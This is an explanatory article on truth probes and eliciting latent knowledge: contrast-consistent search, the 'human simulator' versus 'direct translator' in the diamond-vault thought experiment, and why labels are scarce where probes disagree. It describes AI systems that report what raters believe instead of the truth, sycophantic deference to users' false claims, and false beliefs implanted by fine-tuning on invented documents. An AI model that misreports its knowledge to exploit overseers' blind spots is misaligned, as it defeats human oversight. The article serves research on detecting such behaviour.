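# Whether truth probes disagree only where humans cannot verify the answer

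## How disagreements between probes are meant to reveal what a model believes

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a language model computes while processing a text to estimate the probability that a statement in the text is true. Researchers build these probes because a model's written answers may not reflect the information inside it. A model trained to imitate human writing will repeat common human mistakes, and one trained to get high ratings from people may give false answers that the raters don't catch. If the model's internal numbers still encode whether a statement is true, a probe might detect this directly, without relying on the model's answer.

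A model that predicts human writing can use a record of what people would say about a statement, as well as a record of whether the statement is true. The two records match for most statements, and both give opposite values for a statement and its negation, so a search for the truth record may find either one. One proposal for telling them apart is to find statements on which two probes give opposite answers and have a person establish which answer is right.

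### Activations and probes

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called activations. In GPT-J, an open model from 2021, the list has 4,096 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Many properties of a text, such as whether its tone is positive or negative, seem to correspond to directions in this space, with texts that have the property lying further along the direction than texts that don't. A linear probe is a guess at one such direction. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1.

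Researchers usually find a probe's weights by fitting it to statements that people have labelled true or false. If the labellers share a misconception, the probe that fits their labels best will reproduce it. Where the labellers don't know the answer, there are no labels to fit.

### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to find a truth probe without labeled answers. The method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true.

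The method starts from a set of yes-no questions. From each question the researcher makes a contrast pair, two texts that differ only in the answer at the end. For example, "Are cats mammals? Yes" is $x^+$, and "Are cats mammals? No" is $x^-$. The researcher runs the model on both texts and records the activations for each, $\phi(x^+)$ and $\phi(x^-)$, usually at the last token.

At this point the most conspicuous difference between the two sets of activations is that one set comes from texts ending in "Yes" and the other from texts ending in "No". A probe that merely detected the final word would pass every test that follows. To remove this cue, Burns and colleagues normalised the activations, subtracting from each set its own average:

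$$\tilde{\phi}(x^+) = \phi(x^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde{\phi}(x^-) = \phi(x^-) - \mu^-$$

After the subtraction, the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts no longer form separate clusters. The hope is that any remaining difference between the two texts in a pair has to do with which one is true.

The probe itself is $p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top \tilde{\phi}(x) + b)$, where $\theta$ is the direction, $b$ is an offset and $\sigma$ is the squashing function. Training adjusts $\theta$ and $b$ to make the sum of two penalties, averaged over all the pairs, as small as possible:

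$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. Alone, it would accept a probe that answers 0.5 to everything. The confidence loss rules this out, since it is small only if at least one member of the pair gets a probability near zero. Alone, it would accept a probe that calls every statement false. A few values show how the two work together:

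| $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

After training, the researcher answers a question by averaging the two estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes", $\tilde{p}(q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[p(x^+) + (1 - p(x^-))\right]$, and checking which side of 0.5 the result falls on.

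CCS sorts questions into two groups without establishing which group is the "Yes" group. On the question about cats, a probe with outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 has the same loss as a probe with outputs of 0.1 and 0.9, although the first classifies cats as mammals and the second does not. Swapping true and false across a whole set of questions likewise leaves a consistent probe's loss unchanged.

Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the correct answers and reported the better one. As Roger (2023) pointed out in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, this uses one bit of information (the answer to a single yes-no question) from the test labels. Roger found that with this bit, even random probes with no training averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets. In principle, one can choose between the readings without labels. If two statements land in different groups, exactly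 one of them is true, so the statement that joins them with "and" must be false, and the group it lands in is the false one.

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly (with a correction for their bias towards one answer) and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also put a string of absurd answers before the questions. This reduced the accuracy of one model's direct answers, UnifiedQA's, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The difference suggests a gap between what the model outputs and what it represents, but a prefix of correct answers had a similar effect, so the prefix may simply have confused the model.

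Later work found CCS unreliable, and it now matters mainly for its ideas. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that for any yes-no feature of the questions, some probe reproduces that feature with the best possible loss. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, but in their experiments CCS often learned whichever feature was most prominent in the activations. Its accuracy also varies widely between sets of questions. On Llama 2, an open model from Meta, Schouten and Bloem measured 99% for statements about which country a city is in, but 54%, close to chance, on a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another (*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, 2025). *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports 63% for CCS and 90.9% for a newer label-free method on TruthfulQA, a collection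 of questions that invite popular misconceptions.

Other probes have not closed the gap since. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tried eight probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and many failed. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested detectors on 13 models with hidden beliefs that the experimenter had verified. Every detector that relied on activations did much worse on these models than on models that had merely been told to lie.

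### A short list of candidates

Collin Burns, first author of the CCS paper, did not expect CCS alone to recover the beliefs of a future model that knows more than people do. If such a model still learned by predicting human text, it would presumably represent both whether a statement is true and what a human would say about it, and CCS could find either one. In December 2022 Burns sketched a larger scheme that includes CCS. It centers on truth-like features, which are patterns in the activations that obey the same consistency rules as truth, whether or not they represent truth.

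Burns's first hypothesis was that a model consistently represents only a few truth-like features. The argument is about usefulness. For an arbitrary question and answer, it may help a model's predictions to register whether the answer is true and whether people would think it true. It would seldom help to register whether Bill Gates in particular would think it true, unless the prompt brings Gates up. (The word "consistently" carries some weight. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that directions for factuality can shift as a dialogue goes on, and that directions found by CCS are not immune.)

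The second hypothesis was that researchers can list these features. They would run a search like CCS once, run it again with the added requirement that the new probe be uncorrelated with the first, and continue until no good probe remains. Roger tried a version of this in which each new direction had to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. Schouten and Bloem later reformulated CCS so that one calculation returns a ranked list of directions. They applied it to COPA, a dataset of questions about everyday causes and effects on which CCS does badly. The top direction separated pleasant answers from unpleasant ones. The second predicted the correct answer 70% of the time, so in this small case the list contained something that the top direction did not capture.

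Third, one of the listed features has to be the model's own belief. It might not be, because a model that learns from human text might have no reason to represent truth on matters no human understands. Burns argued that a good enough predictor probably would. Suppose a prompt contains a series of questions too hard for any person, each followed by its correct answer. The predictor should continue the series with more correct answers, if it has the information. To do so, it must detect that the earlier answers were correct, which amounts to representing truth on those questions. Burns put the chance that this hypothesis holds at about 75 to 80%, allowing for some adjustment of the prompts or the training. Burns also guessed that the models of 2022 probably had a feature for what a human would say, but no separate one for truth.

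If all three hypotheses hold, producing the list is most of the work. Picking one item from a list of $n$ takes $\log_2 n$ bits of information, so two candidates require one bit, eight require three, and 1,024 require ten. Burns imagined that one to three bits would remain and thought that even ten would make little difference. Roger doubts that the list would be nearly that short, as do Farquhar and colleagues.

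In the simplest case, two candidate probes remain. The truth candidate, T, tracks what the model itself takes to be true, and the human-belief candidate, H, tracks what some person or group would say is true. The phrase "takes to be true" need not imply that the model has a mind, because the scheme requires only knowledge as Farquhar and colleagues define it, which is whatever in the weights produces consistently successful predictions.

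### What one label can settle

Burns's fourth hypothesis was that tests without human labels could supply the remaining bits of information. A label would supply them more directly, and using labels this way has a precedent in ordinary image classification.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a collection of photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier that responds to the animal and one that responds to the background both get every photograph right. More photographs like these won't help anyone choose between the two classifiers, because they will agree on those as well. But if the photograph shows a cow in the desert, the animal classifier outputs "cow" and the background classifier outputs "camel". A person who looks at the picture can see immediately which classifier to keep. The person's label supplies exactly one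 bit, because it reduces two possibilities to one.

Lee and colleagues turned this into a procedure. They train several classifiers that all fit the labelled data but differ as much as possible on unlabelled data. They then request labels for the unlabelled examples on which the classifiers' outputs differ most, and keep the classifier that gets the most right. They usually used 16 labels, though one was enough in some experiments.

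A disagreement input is a statement to which T and H give opposite answers, and it plays the same role for them as the cow in the desert. If T outputs "true", H outputs "false", and someone establishes that the statement is true, H is eliminated. With a longer list of candidates, each label eliminates those that got the statement wrong, at best half of them, so labels for three well-chosen statements could reduce eight candidates to one. Choosing between the two readings of a CCS probe is the same kind of problem but much easier, because those readings disagree about everything. Any known fact will settle it, including the one about cats, which can't separate T and H because they agree on it.

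The arithmetic assumes that the label is right. If the two candidates start out equally likely, a label from someone who errs one time in ten provides only about half a bit of information, so the procedure needs a trusted label, meaning one from a method reliable enough to override a probe. The arithmetic also assumes that the model is right about the statement. T tracks what the model believes, so if the model is wrong and people are right, a correct label will count in favour of H. Labelling several disagreements gives some protection against both kinds of error, as long as the errors do not all favour the same candidate.

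### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a thought experiment in which an AI runs a vault containing a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a sequence of actions. The developers add a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal, and they train it on scenes simple enough for people to judge. Two different kinds of reporter would do equally well in this training. A direct translator puts the predictor's information about the vault into human terms, while a human simulator gives the answer that a person who saw the video and the list of actions would give. In simple scenes the person is right, so the two reporters agree. Now suppose a thief takes the diamond and rigs the camera to keep showing it. The predictor must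 represent the tampering somehow, since otherwise it could not have forecast the picture. The direct translator therefore answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there. If the labellers made any mistakes during training, the human simulator fits the data better, because it reproduces those mistakes.

The problem of getting the first kind of answer out of a model is called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), after the report. T corresponds to the direct translator and H to the human simulator. Unlike a reporter, which developers train, T and H read patterns already present in the model.

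Paul Christiano, one of the three authors, had drawn a slightly broader distinction earlier in 2021, in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. In the strategy it describes, developers train a model on questions that people can reliably answer and hope that it will answer the rest honestly. Christiano called honest answering the intended policy. Under the instrumental policy, the model answers well only because good answers lower its training loss, so it will stop answering well where people can no longer tell good answers from bad. Predicting what a human would say is one way to follow the instrumental policy. Training might favour this approach because a model that already has to predict people for its task can reuse that ability, whereas it may have to learn a new one to translate its own information into plain language.

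Someone can label the cow in the desert by looking at the picture. In the vault case, the human simulator reproduces the judgement of the same people who would have to label the disagreement, and they are watching the same video. They would confidently answer yes, and their label would select the wrong reporter. Christiano and colleagues designed the case to be hard, and many disagreements between T and H may be nothing like it. But the two probes seem to disagree only where people would get the answer wrong or have no answer, which makes a trusted label hard to get. Perhaps nobody can supply one for any of the disagreements.

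## What the rival probes might be tracking

The human-belief candidate H tracks what "a human" would say, but people disagree. Whose opinion H tracks therefore affects which statements T and H disagree on, and the chance of finding someone who can label them. A specialist can often show that H is wrong if it tracks the average person, but not if it tracks the best conclusion that any person could reach from the same evidence the specialist has.

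### Truth, the model's belief and four kinds of human belief

T can differ from the truth because the model can be mistaken. Researchers can often look up the truth, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that researchers have no well-defined procedure for establishing what a model knows, as opposed to what they think it knows.

"What a human would say" could mean at least four things:

- The typical person's belief is the answer most people would give without preparation.
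- The labeller's belief is the answer of the person who actually supplies the labels, with whatever time, tools and instructions that person has.
- The best expert's belief is the answer a leading specialist would give after reading the case in the usual way.
- The best human conclusion is what people could work out from the same evidence the model has, given unlimited time and no mistakes.

Suppose a model reads sixty pages of hospital notes, followed by the statement "The patient's chest pain comes from the heart." In this invented case, the answer changes at every step:

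| Whose answer | What it rests on | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Typical person | Chest pain suggests a heart attack | True |
| Labeller | A medical student with ten minutes sees a normal heart tracing on page one | False |
| Best expert | A cardiologist knows that a normal tracing doesn't rule out heart disease, and the patient smokes | True |
| Best human conclusion | Months with the notes would show that the pain follows each dose of a tablet that can irritate the gullet | False |
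| The model (T) | A pattern in the blood results, which no person has learned to recognise, points to the heart | True |
| The truth | The tablet is causing the pain | False |

On this statement, T disagrees with a probe for the labeller's belief and with a probe for the best human conclusion. It agrees with the other two, so the statement can't distinguish T from a probe that tracks cardiologists. The model is also wrong here, so a correct label would count against T.

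Most statements don't split people up like this, and a popular misconception may separate only the typical person from the rest.

The human simulator in the vault is closest to the labeller's belief, because it predicts what the person watching the camera would believe. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) introduces a method that trains a model on judgements from evaluators ranging from poor to good, in the hope that the model can then answer as an ideal evaluator would. If a model can distinguish between these levels of evaluator, it may have separate human-belief features for several of them.

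Training probably makes a model more likely to represent some of the four than others. Predicting internet text requires a good idea of what typical people believe and what experts write. Training on ratings rewards a model for tracking what its raters believe. People seldom write down the best human conclusion, so it's less clear why a model would represent it separately from its own conclusion.

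### Probes that follow a character called Alice

Burns guessed that the models of 2022 had only a feature for "what a human would say". If so, they had no separate feature for truth, and no experiment on them could show that a search finds the truth feature rather than the human one. One critic went further and argued that a model trained only to predict text only simulates people. On this view, the nearest thing it has to knowledge is an average of human opinion, which it adjusts for whoever seems to be writing.

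Farquhar and colleagues asked whether a search without labels might return someone else's opinion. Their proof that CCS can accept any feature is short. Take any yes-no feature $h$ of the questions, such as whether the question contains the letter z, and define a probe by $p(x^+) = h(q)$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$. Since $h(q)$ is always 0 or 1, both penalties vanish:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[h(q) - (1 - (1 - h(q)))\right]^2 = 0, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{h(q),\, 1 - h(q)\}^2 = 0$$

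A second theorem shows that a trained probe can be turned into a probe for any other feature without changing the loss. The conversion replaces each output $p$ with $1 - p$ wherever the trained probe's answer differs from the new feature. A pair with outputs of 0.8 and 0.3 becomes 0.2 and 0.7, and the consistency loss is 0.01 both times. The original confidence loss does change, because it rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. Farquhar and colleagues therefore used a version that treats 0 and 1 alike, which keeps the total loss the same. So a low loss can't show that a probe is T, or even that it tracks anyone's belief.

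To see what training finds in practice, the researchers first gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from 2022, film reviews to classify as positive or negative. They added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the other half. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance, and many of the CCS probes sorted banana from shed perfectly. (Both texts in a contrast pair end in the same added word, so a plain banana detector would fail the consistency test. The probe has to combine the added word with the answer before it, and subtracting the averages doesn't remove that combination.)

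In the next experiment, the prompt introduces Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. It then gives her opinion of the review, but the researchers chose that opinion at random. The probes accurately predicted Alice's opinion but not whether the review was positive.

A subtler version left the opinion unstated. The task was to identify the topic of a short text. In the worked examples, Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, because Alice is an anti-capitalist. Half the test texts were about companies. Farquhar and colleagues trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting values. Almost half gave Alice's wrong answer on the texts about companies, while the probes did relatively well on the other texts.

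Alice's opinion belongs to one invented person whom the prompt has made relevant, so it falls outside the four kinds of human belief. This suggests that the candidates on Burns's list could vary with the prompt. Other details of the prompt also affect the probes. Telling Chinchilla to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths improved their accuracy on TruthfulQA, although such an instruction shouldn't change the information the model has learned.

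The evidence that these probes track beliefs is weaker than it first looks. According to a footnote in the paper, a probe could succeed in the film experiment by checking whether Alice's word "positive" or "negative" matches the word at the end, which requires no representation of Alice's mind. The anti-capitalist result is harder to explain this way, but it didn't appear in T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, and even in Chinchilla, Alice's view of companies had little effect on two simpler label-free methods. The team also tried to find probes that followed a political group's mistaken beliefs, but the ones they got were inconsistent and inaccurate. Most of the team still put 90 to 95% probability on the idea that methods like CCS can find other parties' beliefs, and one member put 75%.

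Five of the authors also said they were more than 95% confident that CCS was unlikely to be directly useful in a strategy for making AI systems safe. They were about 70% confident of the same for the wider family of label-free methods based on consistency. The things that would change their minds included evidence that a model stores its own knowledge differently from the knowledge of characters it simulates, and an objective way to tell whether the model's own knowledge is on the list.

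### How many candidates there could be

Burns expected a handful of truth-like features. Farquhar and colleagues expected many, because tracking superstitions and the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people would help predict internet text. A more capable model might also simulate other AI systems, including one whose answers match its own on everything except the question under test.

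A commenter on Burns's proposal argued that the number could be exponential. Suppose the activations have $d$ coordinates and the model stores each fact in a coordinate of its own. Fact number $i$ is then the vector $e_i$, with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, and its negation is $-e_i$. Now take any direction $\theta$ whose entries are all $+1$ or $-1$. Its readings are

$$\theta \cdot e_i = \theta_i, \qquad \theta \cdot (-e_i) = -\theta_i$$

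$\theta$ assigns a confident answer to every fact and the opposite answer to its negation, so it passes the consistency test whichever signs it has. There are $2^d$ ways to choose the signs. Three facts therefore give eight directions, one for each way of marking the facts true or false, and only one of these directions is right about all three.

The commenter didn't think real models store facts like this. They thought a model more likely stores facts in groups, such as the things that Democrats believe and Republicans don't. Truth would then be one combination of groups, and $k$ groups would still allow $2^k$ combinations.

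In reply, another commenter argued that a model can't hold exponentially many features because it has to store them in its parameters, so the number of features grows only a little faster than the square of $d$. But this commenter was counting independent pieces of information, while the first was counting directions with a low CCS loss, and a few hundred independent pieces are enough to produce an astronomical number of such directions. The first commenter allowed that restricting the search to "actual features" might work better, but didn't know what condition would pick them out.

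A huge list needn't be fatal, since narrowing $2^k$ candidates down to one takes only $k$ bits, but those bits have to come from labels on questions that people can check. If every fact has its own coordinate, a label for one fact settles only that fact's sign, so labels on checkable questions would not settle any of the others. If facts are grouped, one label can settle a whole group, provided the group contains a checkable question. For a group made up entirely of questions that nobody can check, both signs would remain possible.

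The commenter also suggested a way to avoid choosing among the candidates. An overseer checking whether an AI's action is harmful could reject the action if any sufficiently consistent and prominent candidate classes it with the bad cases. This would catch the harms that T detects, as long as T is among the candidates, but it would also reject harmless actions that look bad to people.

More recent results are mixed on how uniform the truth representation is. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) found that in Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model, a single direction separates true statements from false ones on facts the model knows, and further dimensions add nothing. This is hard to reconcile with separate coordinates for separate facts. But the model is small, and the test doesn't rule out other directions that track what particular people believe. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*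 (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found much less uniformity. The direction varied with the layer, and it emerged later in the network for reasoning tasks than for factual ones. Instructing the model to judge correctness also changed the geometry.

### Whether models keep other people's beliefs separate

To test whether children understand other minds, psychologists use stories in which a character misses something the reader sees, such as someone moving a toy. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) gave such stories to two open models with about seven billion parameters each. Probes fitted to the models' attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, could read off both what the character believed and what was true in the story. Many heads mainly carried the facts of the story, while a smaller set carried both. Shifting the activations along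 the probes' directions changed the models' answers, so the models seem to use this information. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found similar heads in models that handle more than text.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that the representation of the all-knowing reader's view stays fairly stable when the wording of a prompt changes, but the representation of the character's belief shifts even with changes that should be irrelevant. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions represent beliefs more reliably.

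*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) gives a more detailed account. They gave models short texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." To find where a model keeps the colour, they copied a small part of its activations from one text into another and checked whether the answer changed. They found that the model keeps the colour in a "slot" used for both belief and reality. A part of the activations they identified with questions about Anna's belief also controlled answers about the real cup, with 87 to 95% of its usual effect in the main tests.

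The difference between belief and reality lay elsewhere, at the point where the question is asked. One set of directions there makes the model answer with Anna's colour, and another, nearly at right angles to the first, makes it answer with the real colour. Steele and colleagues call these routers. Copying in the belief router switched the answer to Anna's colour every time, and copying in the reality router did the reverse. In one model, OLMo-2, removing the belief router reduced accuracy on questions about Anna's belief from 96% to zero. When a question mentioned neither belief nor reality, the answer was usually the real colour.

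Some of their texts did not state Anna's belief, so the model had to infer it from what she had seen. Changing which event the observer saw changed the model's answer in about 99% of cases. A human simulator would need to make the same kind of inference. The inferred belief fills the same slot as a belief stated in the text. A companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, 2026), reports that the same arrangement handles fiction, counterfactuals and statements about other times.

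If a model computes whose view is relevant each time a question comes up, a list of fixed directions could miss many of the candidates. The router for reality is distinct from the one for belief, which is encouraging for telling T from H because Farquhar and colleagues hoped to find this kind of structural difference. However, "reality" in these texts means whatever the narrator says it is. No test used a cup whose colour the models had learned in training, so the results don't show that a model marks its own knowledge of the world in this way.

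Two other studies make it seem less likely that models specially mark their own views. *Slot Machines* (2026) studied how models track several people in a conversation and found that they represent traits the assistant claims for itself in the same way as traits of third parties. This is indirect evidence, because it concerns self-descriptions rather than factual knowledge. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, studied models that give in to a user's false claim. They found that the internal components behind this deference also support ordinary updating on new information, and that the deference persists when there is no user approval to gain. So when a user asserts something false, the model may be partly revising its own answer rather than keeping it and reporting the user's, which could make T and a probe for the user's belief agree.

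Models' answers also confuse what a user believes with what is true. When asked to confirm that a user holds a false belief, models often judge whether the belief is true and reject it, according to *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026). Adding one instruction largely corrects this mistake, so the models evidently could distinguish the belief from the fact.

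### Changing a model's belief on purpose

A weakness of nearly all these experiments is that nobody knows independently what the model believes. To address this, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to give a model a false belief and then probed it. Their 24 false claims ranged from plausible news events to gravity following an inverse cube law. One was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

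They compared three ways of implanting a claim in Llama 3.3 70B. The first used the best of 20 persuasive prompts. The second edited the weights associated with individual facts, which worked poorly. The third fine-tuned the model on a mix of 40,000 ordinary web texts and 40,000 invented documents, including news articles and textbooks, that treated the claim as true.

After the document training, models generally behaved as if they believed all but the most absurd claims. They used the wrong temperature when writing software for a smart oven, and stuck to it when a second model argued against them for four turns. Models given only the prompt also used the claim in their work, but often abandoned it when challenged.

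Slocum and colleagues then applied a standard truth probe, fitted to 200 general-knowledge questions. For most claims, it classified the implanted version as true and the original fact as false in both the trained and the prompted models, although the prompted models readily gave the claim up. A standard truth probe may therefore be tracking something like "true according to the present context", which only sometimes matches a settled belief. The kind of prompt seems to matter, because Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found that prompts to play a historical figure changed what models said but had little effect on their truth representation.

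In a stricter test, the researchers looked for any direction that could expose the implanted falsehoods. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and included 20 topics they had left alone. They fitted a probe to 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. The probes identified most of the false claims as false, but missed all the invented events dated after the model's training data ended and three of the five dated before. No linear probe of this kind could tell the implanted belief from real knowledge for the events that were missed.

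A probe's ability to separate an implanted claim from real knowledge doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the claim. The invented documents contained more expressions of surprise than normal web pages do, and the probe partly responded to how ordinary a statement seemed. Slocum and colleagues included the true implanted claims to control for such cues, but they don't consider the control complete.

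Implanting a false belief in a model can make the probes disagree about a claim that anyone can check in a cookbook. If the training has worked, T should output "true" for the claim that cakes should be baked at 450°F, while a probe for typical human belief outputs "false". The human-belief probe then scores better against the correct label, even though T is working as intended. The researchers who implanted the claim could allow for this by scoring the probes against what they trained the model to believe, but they would have no such record for a mistake that a model picked up in ordinary training.

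## Why labels may be missing exactly where the probes disagree

Implanting a false belief in a model makes the probes disagree about something anyone can look up, but only because it makes T wrong. For beliefs a model acquires in ordinary training, a short argument seems to show that T and H never disagree on a question people can check.

### The argument

Each statement $x$ has a true answer $t(x)$, an answer from the labellers $L(x)$, and an answer from each probe, $T(x)$ and $H(x)$. Let $C$ be the set of checkable questions and $D$ the set on which T and H give opposite answers. The argument has three premises:

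1. *Correct labels.* On every question in $C$, the labellers give the true answer, so $L(x) = t(x)$.
2. *A knowledgeable model.* On every question in $C$, the model knows the true answer, so $T(x) = t(x)$.
3. *A faithful copy.* On every question in $C$, H gives the labellers' answer, so $H(x) = L(x)$.

For any question in $C$, it follows that

$$T(x) = t(x) = L(x) = H(x)$$

and so no question in $C$ is also in $D$. The question about cats and mammals is in $C$, and the probes agree on it. The question about the stolen diamond is in $D$, and the people watching the camera can't check it.

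The reasoning is valid, so $C$ and $D$ can overlap only if a premise is false. The labels on checkable questions are correct almost by definition, because a question counts as checkable only if the labellers can answer it reliably. H is a faithful copy only if it tracks the people who supply the labels, working with the same tools and the same amount of time.

Although the assumption of a knowledgeable model looks the easiest to break, a model's ignorance of something a person can check seldom makes the probes disagree, because H comes from the same model. For example, a person can open a drawer and see whether there is a spoon in it. If the model has no information about what is in the drawer, it can't predict what that person will say.

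This point has a more exact form. Suppose T outputs the probability $p$ that the model assigns to a statement being true, and H outputs the probability $h$ that it assigns to the labellers calling the statement true. Let $e$ be the probability it assigns to the labellers being wrong. Then

$$|p - h| \le e$$

because "the statement is true" and "the labellers call it true" differ only when the labellers are wrong. If T outputs 0.9 and H outputs 0.1, $e$ must be at least 0.8. A sharp disagreement therefore arises only where the model's own probabilities imply that people will probably get the answer wrong, whether or not the model is right about that. The inequality assumes that the two probes read from one coherent set of probabilities, which a real network may not have.

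A single counterexample refutes the claim that $C$ and $D$ never overlap. A weaker claim is that they seldom overlap. Suppose the labellers are wrong on 1% of checkable questions, the model is wrong on 2%, and H fails to match the labellers on 3%. T and H can then disagree on at most 6% of these questions, or 600 in 10,000, and a few such disagreements are enough to choose between two probes. A computer can run both probes on millions of statements and list the disagreements, so rarity alone isn't much of an obstacle. The cause of each disagreement matters more, because it determines which probe the label will match.

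### Degrees of checkability

Whether people can check a question depends on who they are, what they can spend and when they try.

| What it takes to establish the answer | Example |
|---|---|
| One unaided person and a minute | Are cats mammals? |
| An expert | Does a normal heart tracing rule out heart disease? |
| A team with tools and plenty of time | Does this long program contain a security flaw? |
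| Evidence that doesn't exist yet | Will this bridge still be standing in ten years? |
| Nothing could establish it | Was the number of birds alive on 1 January 1800 even? |

A question can become easier to check over time. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call a fact observable for someone who has direct access to it, and latent for someone who can at best infer it. One of their examples is Neptune, which is too faint to see with the naked eye. Astronomers inferred its existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. It remained latent for them until September 1846, when Johann Galle saw it through a telescope, about one degree from the calculated position.

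People can't always check a fact, even when they have the same data as the machine. For example, a drone sends a person its camera pictures and laser distance measurements. The drone's software can use the measurements to estimate the shapes of nearby objects, but the person can't interpret the measurements.

Labels can also be missing for questions that are easy to check, in which case a larger budget can supply them. Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Active Learning with Abstention Feedbacks*, mention lung cancer screening, which doctors recommend only for people at high risk. Data on whether low-risk people have the disease are therefore often unavailable, although a scan could provide them.

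The argument applies separately at each level of the table, as long as H tracks people working at that level. Questions that nothing could settle, such as whether the number of birds was even, are mostly harmless because the model is unlikely to know the answer.

People who can't answer a question may admit it, or they may be confident and wrong. If they admit it, an accurate H should output something close to 0.5, so the two probes don't give clearly opposite answers even if T's output is near 0 or 1. People must have a firm opinion for H to output a confident "false" where T outputs a confident "true", and if T is right, that opinion is mistaken. The clearest disagreements are therefore likely to be cases of misplaced confidence, like the diamond in the vault.

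### When the labellers make mistakes

Labellers sometimes get even easy questions wrong. A few mistakes create some disagreements to examine, but these can be misleading. Suppose H copies the labellers perfectly and T is always right. Whenever the two disagree on a labelled question, the label matches H's answer, which is wrong. Every such disagreement is therefore a labelling error that counts in favour of H.

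Suppose people label 9,000 statements with 99% accuracy:

| | Statements | Labels matching T | Labels matching H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labellers right | 8,910 | 8,910 | 8,910 |
| Labellers wrong | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Total | 9,000 | 8,910 | 9,000 |

T scores 99% against the labels and H scores 100%. If the researcher looks only at the 90 cases where T and H disagree, the labels match H in all of them. Improving the labellers' accuracy to 99.9% reduces the disagreements to nine, and the labels still match H in all nine. Collecting more labels of the same kind only makes the wrong choice look more certain.

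It is extreme to assume that H copies every human error, because some errors are slips that nobody could predict. If a tired labeller presses the wrong key, both T and an H that outputs the most likely human answer will be right. Suppose 60 of the 90 errors are slips and the other 30 come from a shared misconception. The probes then disagree on only 30 statements, and T still matches 8,910 labels while H matches 8,940. Having several people label each statement would remove most of the slips, but it would leave the 30 errors that give H the higher score.

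When the probes disagree, the label must match one of them, and it can match T only if H fails to predict the label. So to identify T, a researcher needs at least one of three conditions to hold. The labeller may know better than the people H simulates, through expertise (see "Common misconceptions that experts can correct") or extra time and assistance ("Questions settled by people with better help"). The answer may come from a source other than human judgement, such as a measurement ("Questions settled by records, later events or proofs"). Or H may predict the labellers poorly ("Disagreements caused by a poor simulation of people").

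### What correct feedback can guarantee

Friedl and colleagues prove related results about AI systems that learn from feedback on their answers. They model this with a causal influence diagram, a network whose points stand for facts about the world, the AI's answer and its reward, and whose arrows show what affects what. An evaluator, either a person or an automatic procedure, compares the answer with its own best guess. If a fact is latent for the evaluator, no arrow leads directly from it to the reward.

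Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the answer the AI considers most likely. They compare two football referees. One relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time, so he occasionally makes an honest call that is false. The other has perfect linesmen but wrongly believes that someone has bribed them, so he also makes honest calls that are false. An AI can avoid both problems if it has enough information to settle the question and is capable enough to use it. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, such an AI's best guesses are always true, so rewarding it for true answers also rewards it for honest ones.

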